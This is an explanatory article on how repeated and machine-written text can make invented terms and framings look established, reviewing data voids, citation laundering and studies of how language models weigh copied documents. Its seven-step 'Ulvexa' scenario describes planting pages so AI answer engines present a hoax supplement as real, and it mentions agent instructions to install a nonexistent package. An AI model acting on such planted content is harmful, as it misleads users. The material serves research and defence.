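# How machine-generated text can make new terms and framings look established

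## What makes a term established, and how repetition can imitate it

A term is established when many people use it independently of one another and mean the same thing by it. Readers rarely check this. They judge by whether a search brings up several pages that define the term in much the same way, some of which cite others. Copies of a single text can give the same impression. Language models, such as the one behind a chatbot, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People use them both to write pages and to find out what pages contain, so a newly invented term can pass for accepted vocabulary before anyone has had a reason to adopt it.

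### One invented term in seven steps

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) imagine the seller of a hoax food supplement called "Ulvexa". Their story begins with the name and ends with a chatbot's answer, and it is easy to extend.

The seller first coins the name "Ulvexa", choosing it because the web contains nothing about the word. Readers will not learn later that this was the reason. The seller then publishes one or more pages about Ulvexa that look like ordinary product information, and visitors do not see that one person, the seller, wrote them all. Search engines index the pages, which means adding them to the catalogue that they search, and anybody who types in "Ulvexa" finds the seller's pages at the top of the results. A page usually has to beat others to get there, and readers cannot tell from the results that these pages had no competition.

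The fourth step is retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and passes them to a language model to use in its answer. Suppose the seller has written in a parents' forum that nothing but Ulvexa helped their child, and has urged other parents to look it up. One parent asks an AI answer engine (a chatbot or search product that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations) whether Ulvexa is safe. The engine returns a confidently worded paragraph with a handful of links. As Guerra and colleagues point out, an ordinary results page would have shown an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source among them. The parent doesn't see that warning in the written answer. The parent also seems to be inquiring independently, even though the seller supplied the search term.

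Other writers now repeat the name. A blogger puts Ulvexa in a list of supplements, and a website full of machine-written health articles gives it an entry. A reader who finds both sees different wording on different sites and gets the impression that many independent people accept the term. This impression is called apparent consensus, and it is right if there are independent sources behind it. A source is independent if its author had grounds for the statement other than a source already counted. The blogger and the website relied only on the seller's page, so all three count as one independent source.

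In the sixth step, somebody cites the name. A student's review of supplements cites the blog, and a later author cites the review. Readers see a properly formatted reference and would have to trace it back through each text to reach the seller. In citation laundering, an unsupported statement passes through successive citations like these until its origin is hidden and it looks well sourced. In the last step, a company gathers web pages as training data, the text a language model learns from before anyone uses it. If the collection includes the Ulvexa pages and the model learns from them, it can describe the supplement without a search, and the reader sees a plain statement with no link to follow.

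Real terms skip steps or take them in another order, and many invented names never spread beyond the page where they first appear. But the early steps do work on real systems. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, planting one page was sometimes enough to get its content into the answer.

### What an established term has

An established term has independent users, a stable meaning and a record of use over time, and it helps people draw a distinction. Dictionary editors have turned most of these criteria into working rules. The American publisher Merriam-Webster keeps a database of nearly 17 million examples of words in use, each with its context and source. According to Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary*, its editors look for use that is frequent, widespread and meaningful. Frequent use has to last longer than a passing fashion, and widespread use has to extend across industries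 or regions. Meaningful use requires people to use the word for what it means. Merriam-Webster leaves out the word famous for being the longest in English because people only use it as an example of a very long word.

The *Oxford English Dictionary* has similar requirements. Katherine Connor Martin, then its head of US dictionaries, told Longreads (2017) that editors want widespread evidence from a variety of sources over a significant period and tend to wait before adding a new word. "On fleek", which Kayla Newman invented in a short online video in 2014, spread through popular English within months but was still not in the dictionary three years later. Oxford Dictionaries' *How do you decide if new words should enter the dictionary?* states the independence requirement most plainly. A term becomes a candidate once it is used in different sources, "not just by one writer".

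Time is the most flexible of these requirements. Emily Brewster, an editor at Merriam-Webster, told Word Smarts that a word usually has five or ten years to become established, but that "COVID-19" was added 34 days after it was coined. She said the wait is getting shorter because words now spread faster. The wait is useful because it gives people time to drop a word. If editors shorten it, they have to rely more on the number and variety of sources, and copied pages inflate the number.

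A general dictionary is too coarse a test for technical vocabulary. Merriam-Webster treats words used only within one profession as perfectly good words, even though the average adult will never meet them and the dictionary doesn't list them. Within a profession, much depends on whether a term marks a distinction people need. For example, linguists who study new words separate a nonce word, made for a single occasion, from a neologism, which a community is taking up. Poix and Shevchenko (2025) could hardly explain their concern about online dictionaries in *The challenge of AI-generated neology* without a similar pair of terms. By contrast, nobody would lose a useful distinction if "Ulvexa" disappeared.

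### Older than language models

In circular citation, a source appears to confirm a statement that it took, directly or indirectly, from the text it now supports. Wikipedia gave rise to well-known cases long before chatbots. One concerns "fluffle", supposedly the word for a group of rabbits. The linguist Ben Zimmer dated the stages of this case in 2023 on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. *fluffle* (Lighter, 2026) is a later post in the same thread.

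On July 30, 2007, a Wikipedia user wrote, without a source, that "fluffle" was a common name for a group of rabbits or hares in parts of northern Canada. In April 2008, *New World Encyclopedia*, a website run by the Unification Church, copied the text of the rabbit article, including that sentence. A Wikipedia editor who could not verify the sentence deleted it in February 2010, but the copy stayed up. In September 2013, a Reddit user posted the word as a cheering fact. Thought Catalog included it in a list of such facts within a week, and in March 2014 BuzzFeed ran a longer list that linked to *New World Encyclopedia*. Readers who followed the link found the same claim in an encyclopedia, and would not have guessed that it was copied from a sentence Wikipedia had deleted four years earlier. In 2015 the claim returned to Wikipedia, now with a source dated 2011.

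By June 2023 Lighter was getting 295,000 raw Google results for "fluffle". In *Who Coined the Word “Fluffle” to Refer to a Group of Rabbits?*, the hosts of A Way with Words, a radio programme about language, still judged that many more people needed to use it in all kinds of media. They added that collective nouns for animals are mostly showpieces, which people talk about but seldom use. Merriam-Webster makes the same complaint about the longest word. Disney has since used "fluffle" in *Zootopia 2* (2025), and it may yet become the ordinary English word for a group of rabbits, but that would not make the claim about northern Canada any truer.

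Other people were meanwhile exploiting rare words on purpose. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls reading online forums in 2016 whose members discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few people used. New brands had long chosen unusual names for a similar reason, but the forum members wanted to surround a term with material that would draw the searcher further in. They did not care which website the searcher reached or who got credit for the term. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, named this weakness a data void, meaning a search phrase for which little or no reliable material exists, so that whoever publishes first supplies the answer. boyd writes that search engines at the time made matters worse because they always tried to return something and never reported that there was too little information.

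Golebiewski and boyd described five ways to exploit such a void. Manipulators can rush to fill the gap after breaking news, take over outdated terms, split one subject between rival phrases, or take advantage of loaded questions that reputable writers have not addressed. They can also coin strategic new terms, filling the web with pages about a phrase before pushing it into public discussion so that people will look it up. Golebiewski and boyd's best-known example is "crisis actors", which conspiracy theorists promoted after mass shootings to suggest that the victims were performers. This was a new meaning for an older phrase that had referred literally to the employment of actors, according to Assembly Fellowship (2020), a project on disinformation.

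Rival phrases can split a subject even when neither has a new meaning. Guerra and colleagues retell the case of a Vatican scandal in the summer of 2018, when "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first brought up separate clusters of pages about the same events. Each phrase carried a framing, a choice of words and emphasis that favours one way of understanding a subject already under discussion. Framings are harder to trace than invented names because every word in them is familiar, and there may be no first appearance to date.

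### What machine-written text may change

People had to write or copy all of those pages, but a language model can produce a page in seconds at almost no cost. Getting a page noticed has not become easier to the same degree. Guerra and colleagues observe that old, well-known web domains, whose pages search engines index automatically, are still scarce and expensive. Language models therefore increase the number of pages about a term more than the prominence of those pages.

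*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and finds that the growth is speeding up. The estimate does not measure how many of those pages repeat one another or contain new terms.

Fluent machine text can imitate the evidence that dictionary editors look for. Poix and Shevchenko found an example while studying French nouns that end in *-ance*. One candidate was *apeurance*, which they translate as "afearance". They found it in two little-known books, from 1930 and 2016, and in an anonymous example sentence on the French Wiktionary. The online dictionary La langue française also had three literary quotations, attributed to Henri de la Fontel, Claire Valmont and Étienne Lebrun, none of whom exists. The site's founder explained that for less than a year it had used OpenAI's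 models to make up quotations where it had no real ones. The site labelled them as fictional, but a program that collected the sentences without the labels would count three more users of the word.

Poix and Shevchenko then asked a chatbot for a dictionary entry on "afearance". It gave a pronunciation, two definitions, an origin in late Middle English and the label "archaic". In reply to a follow-up, it produced a history of the word's use in texts from the 14th to 16th centuries and its decline by the 17th. Use over time is the one quality a new word cannot have, but the chatbot supplied the appearance of it on request.

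The last change is that separate texts may be less independent of each other. A few companies' models now help write a great many texts, and those models may share habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities in meaning of 71% to 82%, sometimes with identical phrases. A critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), objects that any two answers to the same request will look alike on such a measure. It found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for convergence. However, the models' own pairs passed two to three times as often, and the critique leaves open whether the effect is real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) offers a more informative comparison, between models and people. Across 23 models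 and 13 languages, it found that most pairs of models were more alike than people were.

These studies measured how similar whole answers were, not whether different models settle on the same new term. If they do, ten writers who each consult a chatbot could publish the same phrase without copying one another, and a reader who looked for a common source would not find one.

### Coinages, errors and planted terms

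A term that spreads through machine-written text may have begun as a useful coinage, when a model gave a good name to something that lacked one and people kept the name because it helped them. Nothing in the dictionaries' criteria rules this out. The editors at Oxford Dictionaries look at what happens to a word after it is invented. They reject most of the invented words people send in, but they count "quark", "spoof" and "hobbit" among those that caught on, because an invented word can fill a gap or describe something new.

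The term may also have begun by accident. The chatbot's history of "afearance" was an error, and it would have spread without anyone meaning to deceive if a hurried lexicographer had copied it into an entry.

Planting is different because somebody chooses the term and places it where others will pick it up. Only planting requires intent, and only from the planter. The list-makers at Thought Catalog and BuzzFeed were not trying to change the English language. A planted term can therefore spread in the same way as an honest mistake, so wide repetition is not evidence of a plot. The evidence is the first dated page and its author's motive. Zimmer had that page for "fluffle" in 2023, but he learned the motive the following year, when he reached two of the friends who had made the word up as undergraduates at the University of Alberta and put it on Wikipedia as a joke.

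## Models and simulations of repeated text

A page that uses a term is evidence that the term is established only if its author might have written something different had the term not been established. A blogger who copies the seller's page about the supplement Ulvexa would have copied it whether or not anyone else had heard of Ulvexa, so the blog adds almost no evidence beyond the seller's page.

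### What a copy is worth

Bayes's rule is the standard method for calculating how much evidence should change a probability. Suppose a sceptical reader gives odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, that a term names a recognised concept. The reader then finds a page that uses the term as if everybody knew it. If such a page is three times as likely to exist when the concept is recognised as when it is not, the reader should multiply the odds by three, to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

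Suppose the reader then finds four more pages. If all five authors wrote independently, the reader multiplies the odds by three for each page and reaches 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. If the other four authors copied the first, their pages would exist whichever hypothesis is true, so each copy multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at about 3%. The five pages may look much the same to the reader in both cases.

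Most real pages fall somewhere between these extremes. Two journalists may start from the same press release, for instance, but one of them also phones an expert. A formula from survey statistics converts a number of partly dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the authors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistakes. Agreement alone does not make r high, since careful authors also agree when they are right. Twenty sources count as 20 if r = 0, about 1.9 if r = 0.5, and about 1.1 if r = 0.9. Adding pages doesn't help much after that, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, a million pages count as fewer than two independent ones. As a rough guide, 20 such pages would raise the sceptical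 reader's probability from 1% to about 8%, while 20 independent pages would make the proposition practically certain.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, credits the formula to Kish (1965) and shows that it is exact if the errors are normally distributed, all reports have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated. In Bara's model, several reporters read one source. The source has its own error, with variance σ², and each reporter adds a separate reading error, with variance ν². Averaging m reports leaves a variance of σ² + ν²/m, so adding reporters reduces the reading error but not the source's error. The correlation r between two reports is the source's share of each report's variance, σ²/(σ² + ν²). Reporters who use the same language model may also misread the source in the same way, which raises r further. Nobody knows r for a real set of web pages, so the formula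 is better for showing how quickly extra pages can lose their value as evidence than for scoring a particular term.

The text of the pages does not settle the matter either. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and two reports both give the answer "yes", each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy, the probability of "yes" is 70%. If it is independent, the probability is about 84.5%. The words are identical in both cases, and Bara proves that any rule using only the words must therefore misestimate the probability by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

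Bara also measured the effect of ignoring common origins. A small language model wrote reports estimating the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, and a statistical formula combined the estimates. When the formula treated the reports as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. When the formula allowed for the shared memo, this rate never fell below 85%. The two versions did equally well with 16 reports on 16 different memos. Bara then tried a program that grouped reports by similar wording to find those with a common origin. Its count of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of underlying documents changed fourfold.

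### How language models weigh repeated documents

Bara chose the formula that combined those reports, but nobody chooses how much weight an AI answer engine's language model gives to a fourth page making the same claim. Researchers have to measure that weight, usually by inventing facts that the model cannot already know and varying how often the documents repeat a claim.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 downloadable models two tables that disagreed about a detail of a fictional person, organisation or event. The models generally favoured the table attributed to a government agency over the one attributed to a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models favoured it instead, and the answer probabilities shifted by about 30 points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user had a similar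 effect, about 34 points. Putting both usernames above a single table shifted the probabilities by only about 6 points, so most of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source.

Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. In the main tests, the models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

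Splitting a text into several records can make a language model give it more weight, even when nobody repeats the text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document either as a single search record or as four records of 40 words. With four records, the four small models they tested gave 10 to 33 percentage points more weight to the answer the words supported. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced the weight by 9 to 32 points. A system that splits long pages before passing them to a model could therefore change a source's weight by accident.

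Web copies of a text usually differ in wording. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how such copies affect models' answers, using 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that took a side on them. On a sample of the questions, four models read up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer 75.6% of the time with paraphrases and 63.7% of the time with different documents.

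Clearer prose may explain part of the gap between paraphrases and different documents. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were paragraphs from the open web, most of which Naphade's automatic graders rated as weak. The models that changed their answers also needed fewer different documents than paraphrases to do so. Starting with one document on each side of the question weakened the effect of repetition, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

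Copies seem to have much less effect when all the documents agree. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes an answer from retrieved documents. Each question was about fictional events, and up to five documents all supported the correct answer. They were exact copies, paraphrases or separate documents in different genres. Liu and colleagues report that copies and paraphrases increased correct answers only a little, while varied documents increased them a lot. The results are compatible, since a second copy may not help a model that failed to find the answer in the first. But it can change which answer a model gives when it is choosing between two.

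Copies of the same evidence can raise one model's confidence in a claim and lower another's. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 fictional claims. The models saw the evidence for each claim in one form, in five forms from the same study, or in five forms from five separate studies. Qwen3-4B put the probability of a claim at 87.5% after one form and at 95% after five forms from the same study. Its estimate was less than half a point higher with five separate studies. GPT-5-mini's estimate fell from 76% to 72% with five forms from the same study and rose to 80% with five separate studies. Both models erred, because copies should not change the probability, but GPT-5-mini's error is safer for a reader who wants to know whether a term is established.

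Recognising that reports have a common origin and allowing for it are separate abilities. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which messengers pass on records made by original observers, and tested 13 models on them. In one set of comparisons, repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 2 percentage points. Adding a second messenger with the same record changed them by about 6 points, and giving that messenger a separate record changed them by 59, which is close to the pattern that Bayes's rule requires. The separate record changed the choices of GPT-5.4 by 75 points and those of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol by 42. But a model that discounts reports with a common origin in one arrangement may not do so in another. When the researchers varied the independence of the evidence together with its quality and the observers' past accuracy, independence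 changed the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 points and those of GPT-6 Sol by less than one.

The scenarios in that study stated who had passed on whose record. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, instead used real medical papers, several of which can come from one clinical trial. For three medical claims, they asked GPT-5.5 which of two further papers reported a separate trial, and it was right in all 30 attempts. They then asked it, in fresh conversations, to judge the combined evidence. In all 15 attempts, it counted a later paper from the original trial as independent corroboration. It did not make this error when the added paper was an exact repeat. In two further cases, providing trial identifiers and an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. Three claims is a very small sample, and several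 of the smaller models in the study kept making the error despite the instruction.

The trial papers are the closer comparison for invented terms. Pages about Ulvexa would have different titles, authors and wording but the same origin, and they would have no shared registration number to connect them.

### When answers return to the search collection

In all of these tests, a researcher supplied the copies. On the web, a model's answer can become a page that another model later retrieves. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built an early simulation of this loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They began with collections of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, first answered the questions without searching, and the researchers added these answers to the collections. In each later round, a search method fetched documents,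 the models wrote new answers from them, and the researchers added those answers as well. They ran the loop for ten rounds and removed phrases that would have identified the text as machine-written.

At first, adding generated text mostly improved search results. On one set of trivia questions, a simple keyword search put a document with the right answer in its first five results for 62.5% of questions before the additions and 82% afterwards. But between the first and tenth rounds, this measure fell by an average of 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another. The search methods consistently ranked generated text above human writing, which gradually disappeared from the top results. Chen and colleagues called this effect the "spiral of silence", after a 1974 theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority.

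The models' final answers stayed about as accurate as before, so somebody who checked only the answers would not have noticed that human-written documents were disappearing from the results. The earliest pages about a new term, which might show who coined it and why, could disappear from results in the same way. The main simulation kept the models fixed, so it leaves out any effect of learning from generated text.

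All eight researchers also wrote a sequel, *Breaking the Spiral* (2026). According to Yi Liu's *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), the sequel links a build-up of erroneous documents to repeated failures on particular questions and proposes ways to make retrieval more balanced.

### False claims in cautious articles

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who looked for right answers, Yi Liu tracked wrong ones, recording separately whether an article contained a false claim and whether it endorsed the claim. The experiment used twelve facts, each with one detail changed. One false version changed the guitarist Carlos Santana's birth year from 1947 to 1948, and another changed the location of NASA's 2015 briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston.

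For each of four models, Yi Liu set up a separate community of two writers and ran it for five rounds. The models were Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen3.8. In each round, a writer received twelve texts to turn into a short article for a general audience. Six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the correct one and two supplied background. After two shared rounds, each community split into two branches that differed in the remaining two texts. One branch received the two articles from the previous round, while the other received outside material with the same word limit, in which the false version outnumbered the correct one by three to one.

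The fifth round produced 96 articles in each branch. The counts below come from GLM, which served as the main judge.

| Articles in the final round | With outside material | With recirculated articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| Contain it without explicitly rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
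| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |
| Adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

Recirculation thus made false claims more common and endorsement of them rarer. The evidence for the fall in endorsement is weaker, since its interval includes zero, but a second model that judged the same articles found both changes, with endorsements down from 19 to 9. The evidence for the rise in false claims is also limited. Without recirculation, 85 of the 96 articles already contained the false claim, which is unsurprising because half of every writer's texts stated it. Kimi accounted for six of the seven extra articles. Every DeepSeek article in both branches contained the claim, so its count could not increase.

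The Mars briefing shows how a claim can survive even when no article endorses it. With recirculation, the number of articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six out of eight to all eight, while the number that endorsed it fell from two to none. A typical article reported that "most community posts" placed the event in Houston and that others said Washington. Its author did not vouch for Houston, but the next writer, who had to summarise what people were saying, still received the city's name and a reason to mention it. A phrase such as "some accounts say" attributes the claim to someone else but still repeats it. Recirculation does not preserve everything, since the false quotation of a German minister fell from six articles to four.

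A new term might survive in the same way, although Yi Liu tested only facts. An author who writes "some researchers call this X" hasn't endorsed the term, but the next author still learns the name and probably its meaning. A term may need even less support than a false date to survive, because people can use a word without claiming that anything is true.

In a second experiment, Yi Liu tested whether the false detail in earlier articles made the claim more likely to appear in later ones. He removed the detail and had GLM and DeepSeek write the next articles. In one earlier article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and the rest of the passage stayed the same. Removing the detail did not make the claim less common. Across the twelve facts, the claim appeared without explicit rejection in 35 of 48 new articles when the detail stayed and in 36 of 48 when it was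 removed. A repeat gave 36 in both cases.

The writers could recover the false detail from the outside texts, which still stated it. One new article said that most posts named Houston, even though the edited article no longer did. The edits were also incomplete, because only 28 of the 60 earlier articles in the full test met the conditions for a change. The null result therefore does not prove that old articles have no influence. One of three extra facts that Yi Liu analysed separately was an exception. After a false quotation was removed, GLM stopped repeating it in both runs, while DeepSeek stopped in only one. Correcting one page may work when that page is the main source, as it could be for a very new term.

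### Readers, rankings and corrections

No person read the articles in either simulation, so we don't know whether readers would believe a false venue that appeared in them. Readers might treat a string of hedged reports as a warning, or they might come to believe the claim from seeing it often, as people sometimes do with repeated statements. Yi Liu calls for user studies to find out.

These studies also did not use real search engines. Chen and colleagues used research tools to rank documents in a closed collection, to which they added every machine-written answer. A commercial engine can leave a page out of its index or rank it below an older, better-known site. Yi Liu's writers used no search engine at all, because the simulation fixed the proportion of false to correct texts in advance. The same writers might have dropped the false claims if they had been given more correct texts than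 false ones. The simulation cannot show which mixture a real reader would find.

Nobody in these closed simulations could investigate a claim, publish a rebuttal or ask a website to take a page down. Yi Liu's writers always received two correct texts in every twelve, however far the false version had spread. Chen and colleagues added no new human writing after the start. On the web, a correction can arrive at any time, but it may leave copies of the error in place, as the deletion of the "fluffle" sentence from Wikipedia did.

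## Whether models coin terms and people adopt their words

The language models in those simulations only passed on claims that a researcher had given them. If models also coin terms, a phrase can start to spread without a seller planting it or a group of undergraduates inventing it, though people would still have to adopt it.

### Coining words in experiments

Groups of chatbots sometimes settle on a new word without being asked for one. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) reconstructed the settings in which 25 recent Korean coinages with traceable origins arose. In every session, four copies of one model played members of an online community. The copies received a description of what people had needed a word for, but not the word itself, and talked over twelve episodes. The researchers then asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a coinage only if at least two copies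 gave the same name.

When the copies simply talked, they coined a shared word in 8% to 24% of sessions, depending on the model. Giving them personalities and a community's habits of speech raised this to 38% to 84%. Adding a neutral sentence that listed ways to form Korean words raised it to about 90%. With both additions, GPT-3.5 Turbo never coined a word, while GPT-4o coined one in 20% of sessions and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. Newer models are clearly more able to coin words, but how often they do depends heavily on the setting, so none of these percentages can be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

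In 47% of sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol's groups also produced the same word that Koreans had coined, even though Kim and colleagues used only words that the model had failed to define. The model may have retained some trace of those words from its training data. If it didn't, people and models often coin the same word when they lack one for the same thing.

Models' coinages may also be easy to understand, which would give readers less reason to ask where the words came from. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) compared slang that GPT models made up with slang that people use. It reports that the models' words had more parts, and that GPT-4o chose parts that fitted the intended meaning more closely, while people were more playful.

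Models will also explain terms that somebody else made up. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined pieces of real names to create 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "pericline circuit". They discarded any name that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. On a sample of about 1,000 invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash treated the term as real in 6% of its answers when asked whether it existed, and in 42% when asked what it meant. People who meet an unfamiliar term are more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists, and asking what it means presupposes that it is real. Larger models did not always do better. When asked what a term meant, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 treated it as real in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

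Models that tended to decline questions about invented names also tended to decline questions about rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common names. This suggests that models have trouble telling a term nobody uses from one few people use. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often did better, probably because the search returned nothing. But that advantage may disappear once somebody publishes a page that uses the term. Models also need little text to work out a meaning. In the Korean study, commercial models could define 11% of words newer than their training data when given only the word, and 31% after reading one sentence that used it.

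### No good count of invented terms

In 2026, many programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude models make up vocabulary as they work. *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, from mcp.directory, describes a Reddit discussion from July 6 that drew 376 comments in its first day. The opening post objected to "made-up compound words" and to undefined concepts that ended up in specifications and plans. One programmer's application had a step called "initialVerification", which Claude began abbreviating to "IV" everywhere.

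Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to leave "labels you made up earlier" out of its final summaries and to reintroduce any working vocabulary the reader will need. This confirms that the habit exists, but neither Anthropic nor the Reddit users measured how common it is, and people annoyed by the habit are more likely to join a discussion about it.

Some of the terms that models seem to have invented already existed. "Footgun", one of the words that irritated the Reddit users, is decades-old programmers' slang for a feature that makes it easy to harm yourself. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for Claude's style, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of the odd words turned out to come from less familiar technical fields. Readers can therefore mistake an established term for an invention, as well as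 an invention for an established term, so anyone counting inventions would have to check each term's history.

Louis Abraham sorted descriptions of proposed code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, into eight groups by their vocabulary. Gruber (2026) reports that one group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber attributes the repetitive wording to Claude, but Abraham did not group the descriptions by known author. The figure also measures a style, and a group can grow this way without containing any new terms.

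Invented names are easier to count when there is an official list of real ones. Programmers publish reusable code, called packages, in public registries, so researchers can check whether a package that a model recommends exists. The software company Unblocked cites a 2026 test in which five models invented the same 127 package names. Unblocked's *Why Claude Code Invents Functions Your Codebase Doesn't Have* also describes "react-codeshift", a package that did not exist until the security company Aikido registered the name in January 2026. By then, 237 code repositories on GitHub contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Someone who found these could easily have mistaken them for 237 users of an established tool.

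The studies of similar answers did not show whether different models would settle on the same new term. Models evidently can do so for package names, but they may agree on these more often than on names for ideas, because programmers build package names from a small stock of familiar parts. There is also no registry of the ideas that researchers recognise, as there is for packages.

There is still no good count of the terms that models have invented in papers, code or documentation. For research papers, the closest is in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extracted the scientific terms from 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025. It divided the number of terms in each paper by the number of different words the paper used. This ratio rose steadily in all five fields studied, starting well before ChatGPT, but it doesn't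 separate old terms from new ones or show who coined them.

### From chatbots into speech

Researchers have much better evidence on whether people pick up words from models. The most thorough study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, expanded in July 2026). Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, while someone talking freely has to come up with the words.

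The researchers began with 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept those with at least two speakers who took turns. They also trained a program to select episodes of unscripted talk, which left 824,634 episodes totalling 737,083 hours. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and recorded which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

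Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have used the words ChatGPT favours if OpenAI had not released it in November 2022. For each favoured word, they chose other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined popularity closely followed that of the favoured word before the release. The combined popularity of these words after the release is an estimate of how popular the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT. If the estimate is that 100 episodes would contain "delve" and 144 do, the estimated effect is 44%.

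That was the actual estimate for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. Use rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the evidence for education was weaker. It rose by only 9% in a general sample and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found almost no change on average.

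Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later dropped to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think both changes contributed to the drop. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their estimates.

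Podcasts can't show whether a speaker learned a word from a chatbot, a machine-edited article or another podcaster, so Yakura and colleagues tested the effect of chatbots directly in a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

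The experiment shows that a short conversation with a chatbot can change which words people choose, at least for a few minutes. The researchers describe the effect as comparable in size to the one people have on each other's word choice in conversation. However, participants already knew both synonyms and the pictures showed familiar objects, so nobody had to learn a new concept or decide whether it was a good one.

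### How much research writing models have touched

In research papers, the same favoured words mostly reveal machine assistance, since authors can paste or accept a model's wording directly. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (2026) uses 379 such words to estimate how many papers had help. Its method rests on a simple equation:

q = (1 − β)h + βm

The share of papers that had assistance, β, equals (q − h)/(m − h), where q is the share of papers that contain a given word, h is the share that would contain it if no author had used a model, and m is the share of assisted papers that contain it. Nobody can observe m, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). For example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these" in December 2025, while the expected share, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, was 33%. At least 0.17/0.67 of the abstracts, or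 about 25%, must therefore have had machine help.

Counting a single word gives a low minimum for the share of abstracts written with a model's help, because many assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak therefore looked for papers with at least one word from a large set. Almost every assisted paper contains one, so the minimum is close to the true share. Using 1.2 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 were assisted. A paper counts as assisted even if a model polished only one passage. Among random passages of equal length, they estimated that 68% from discussion sections were assisted, compared with 32% from methods sections. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so the framing a model tends to produce can have more influence there.

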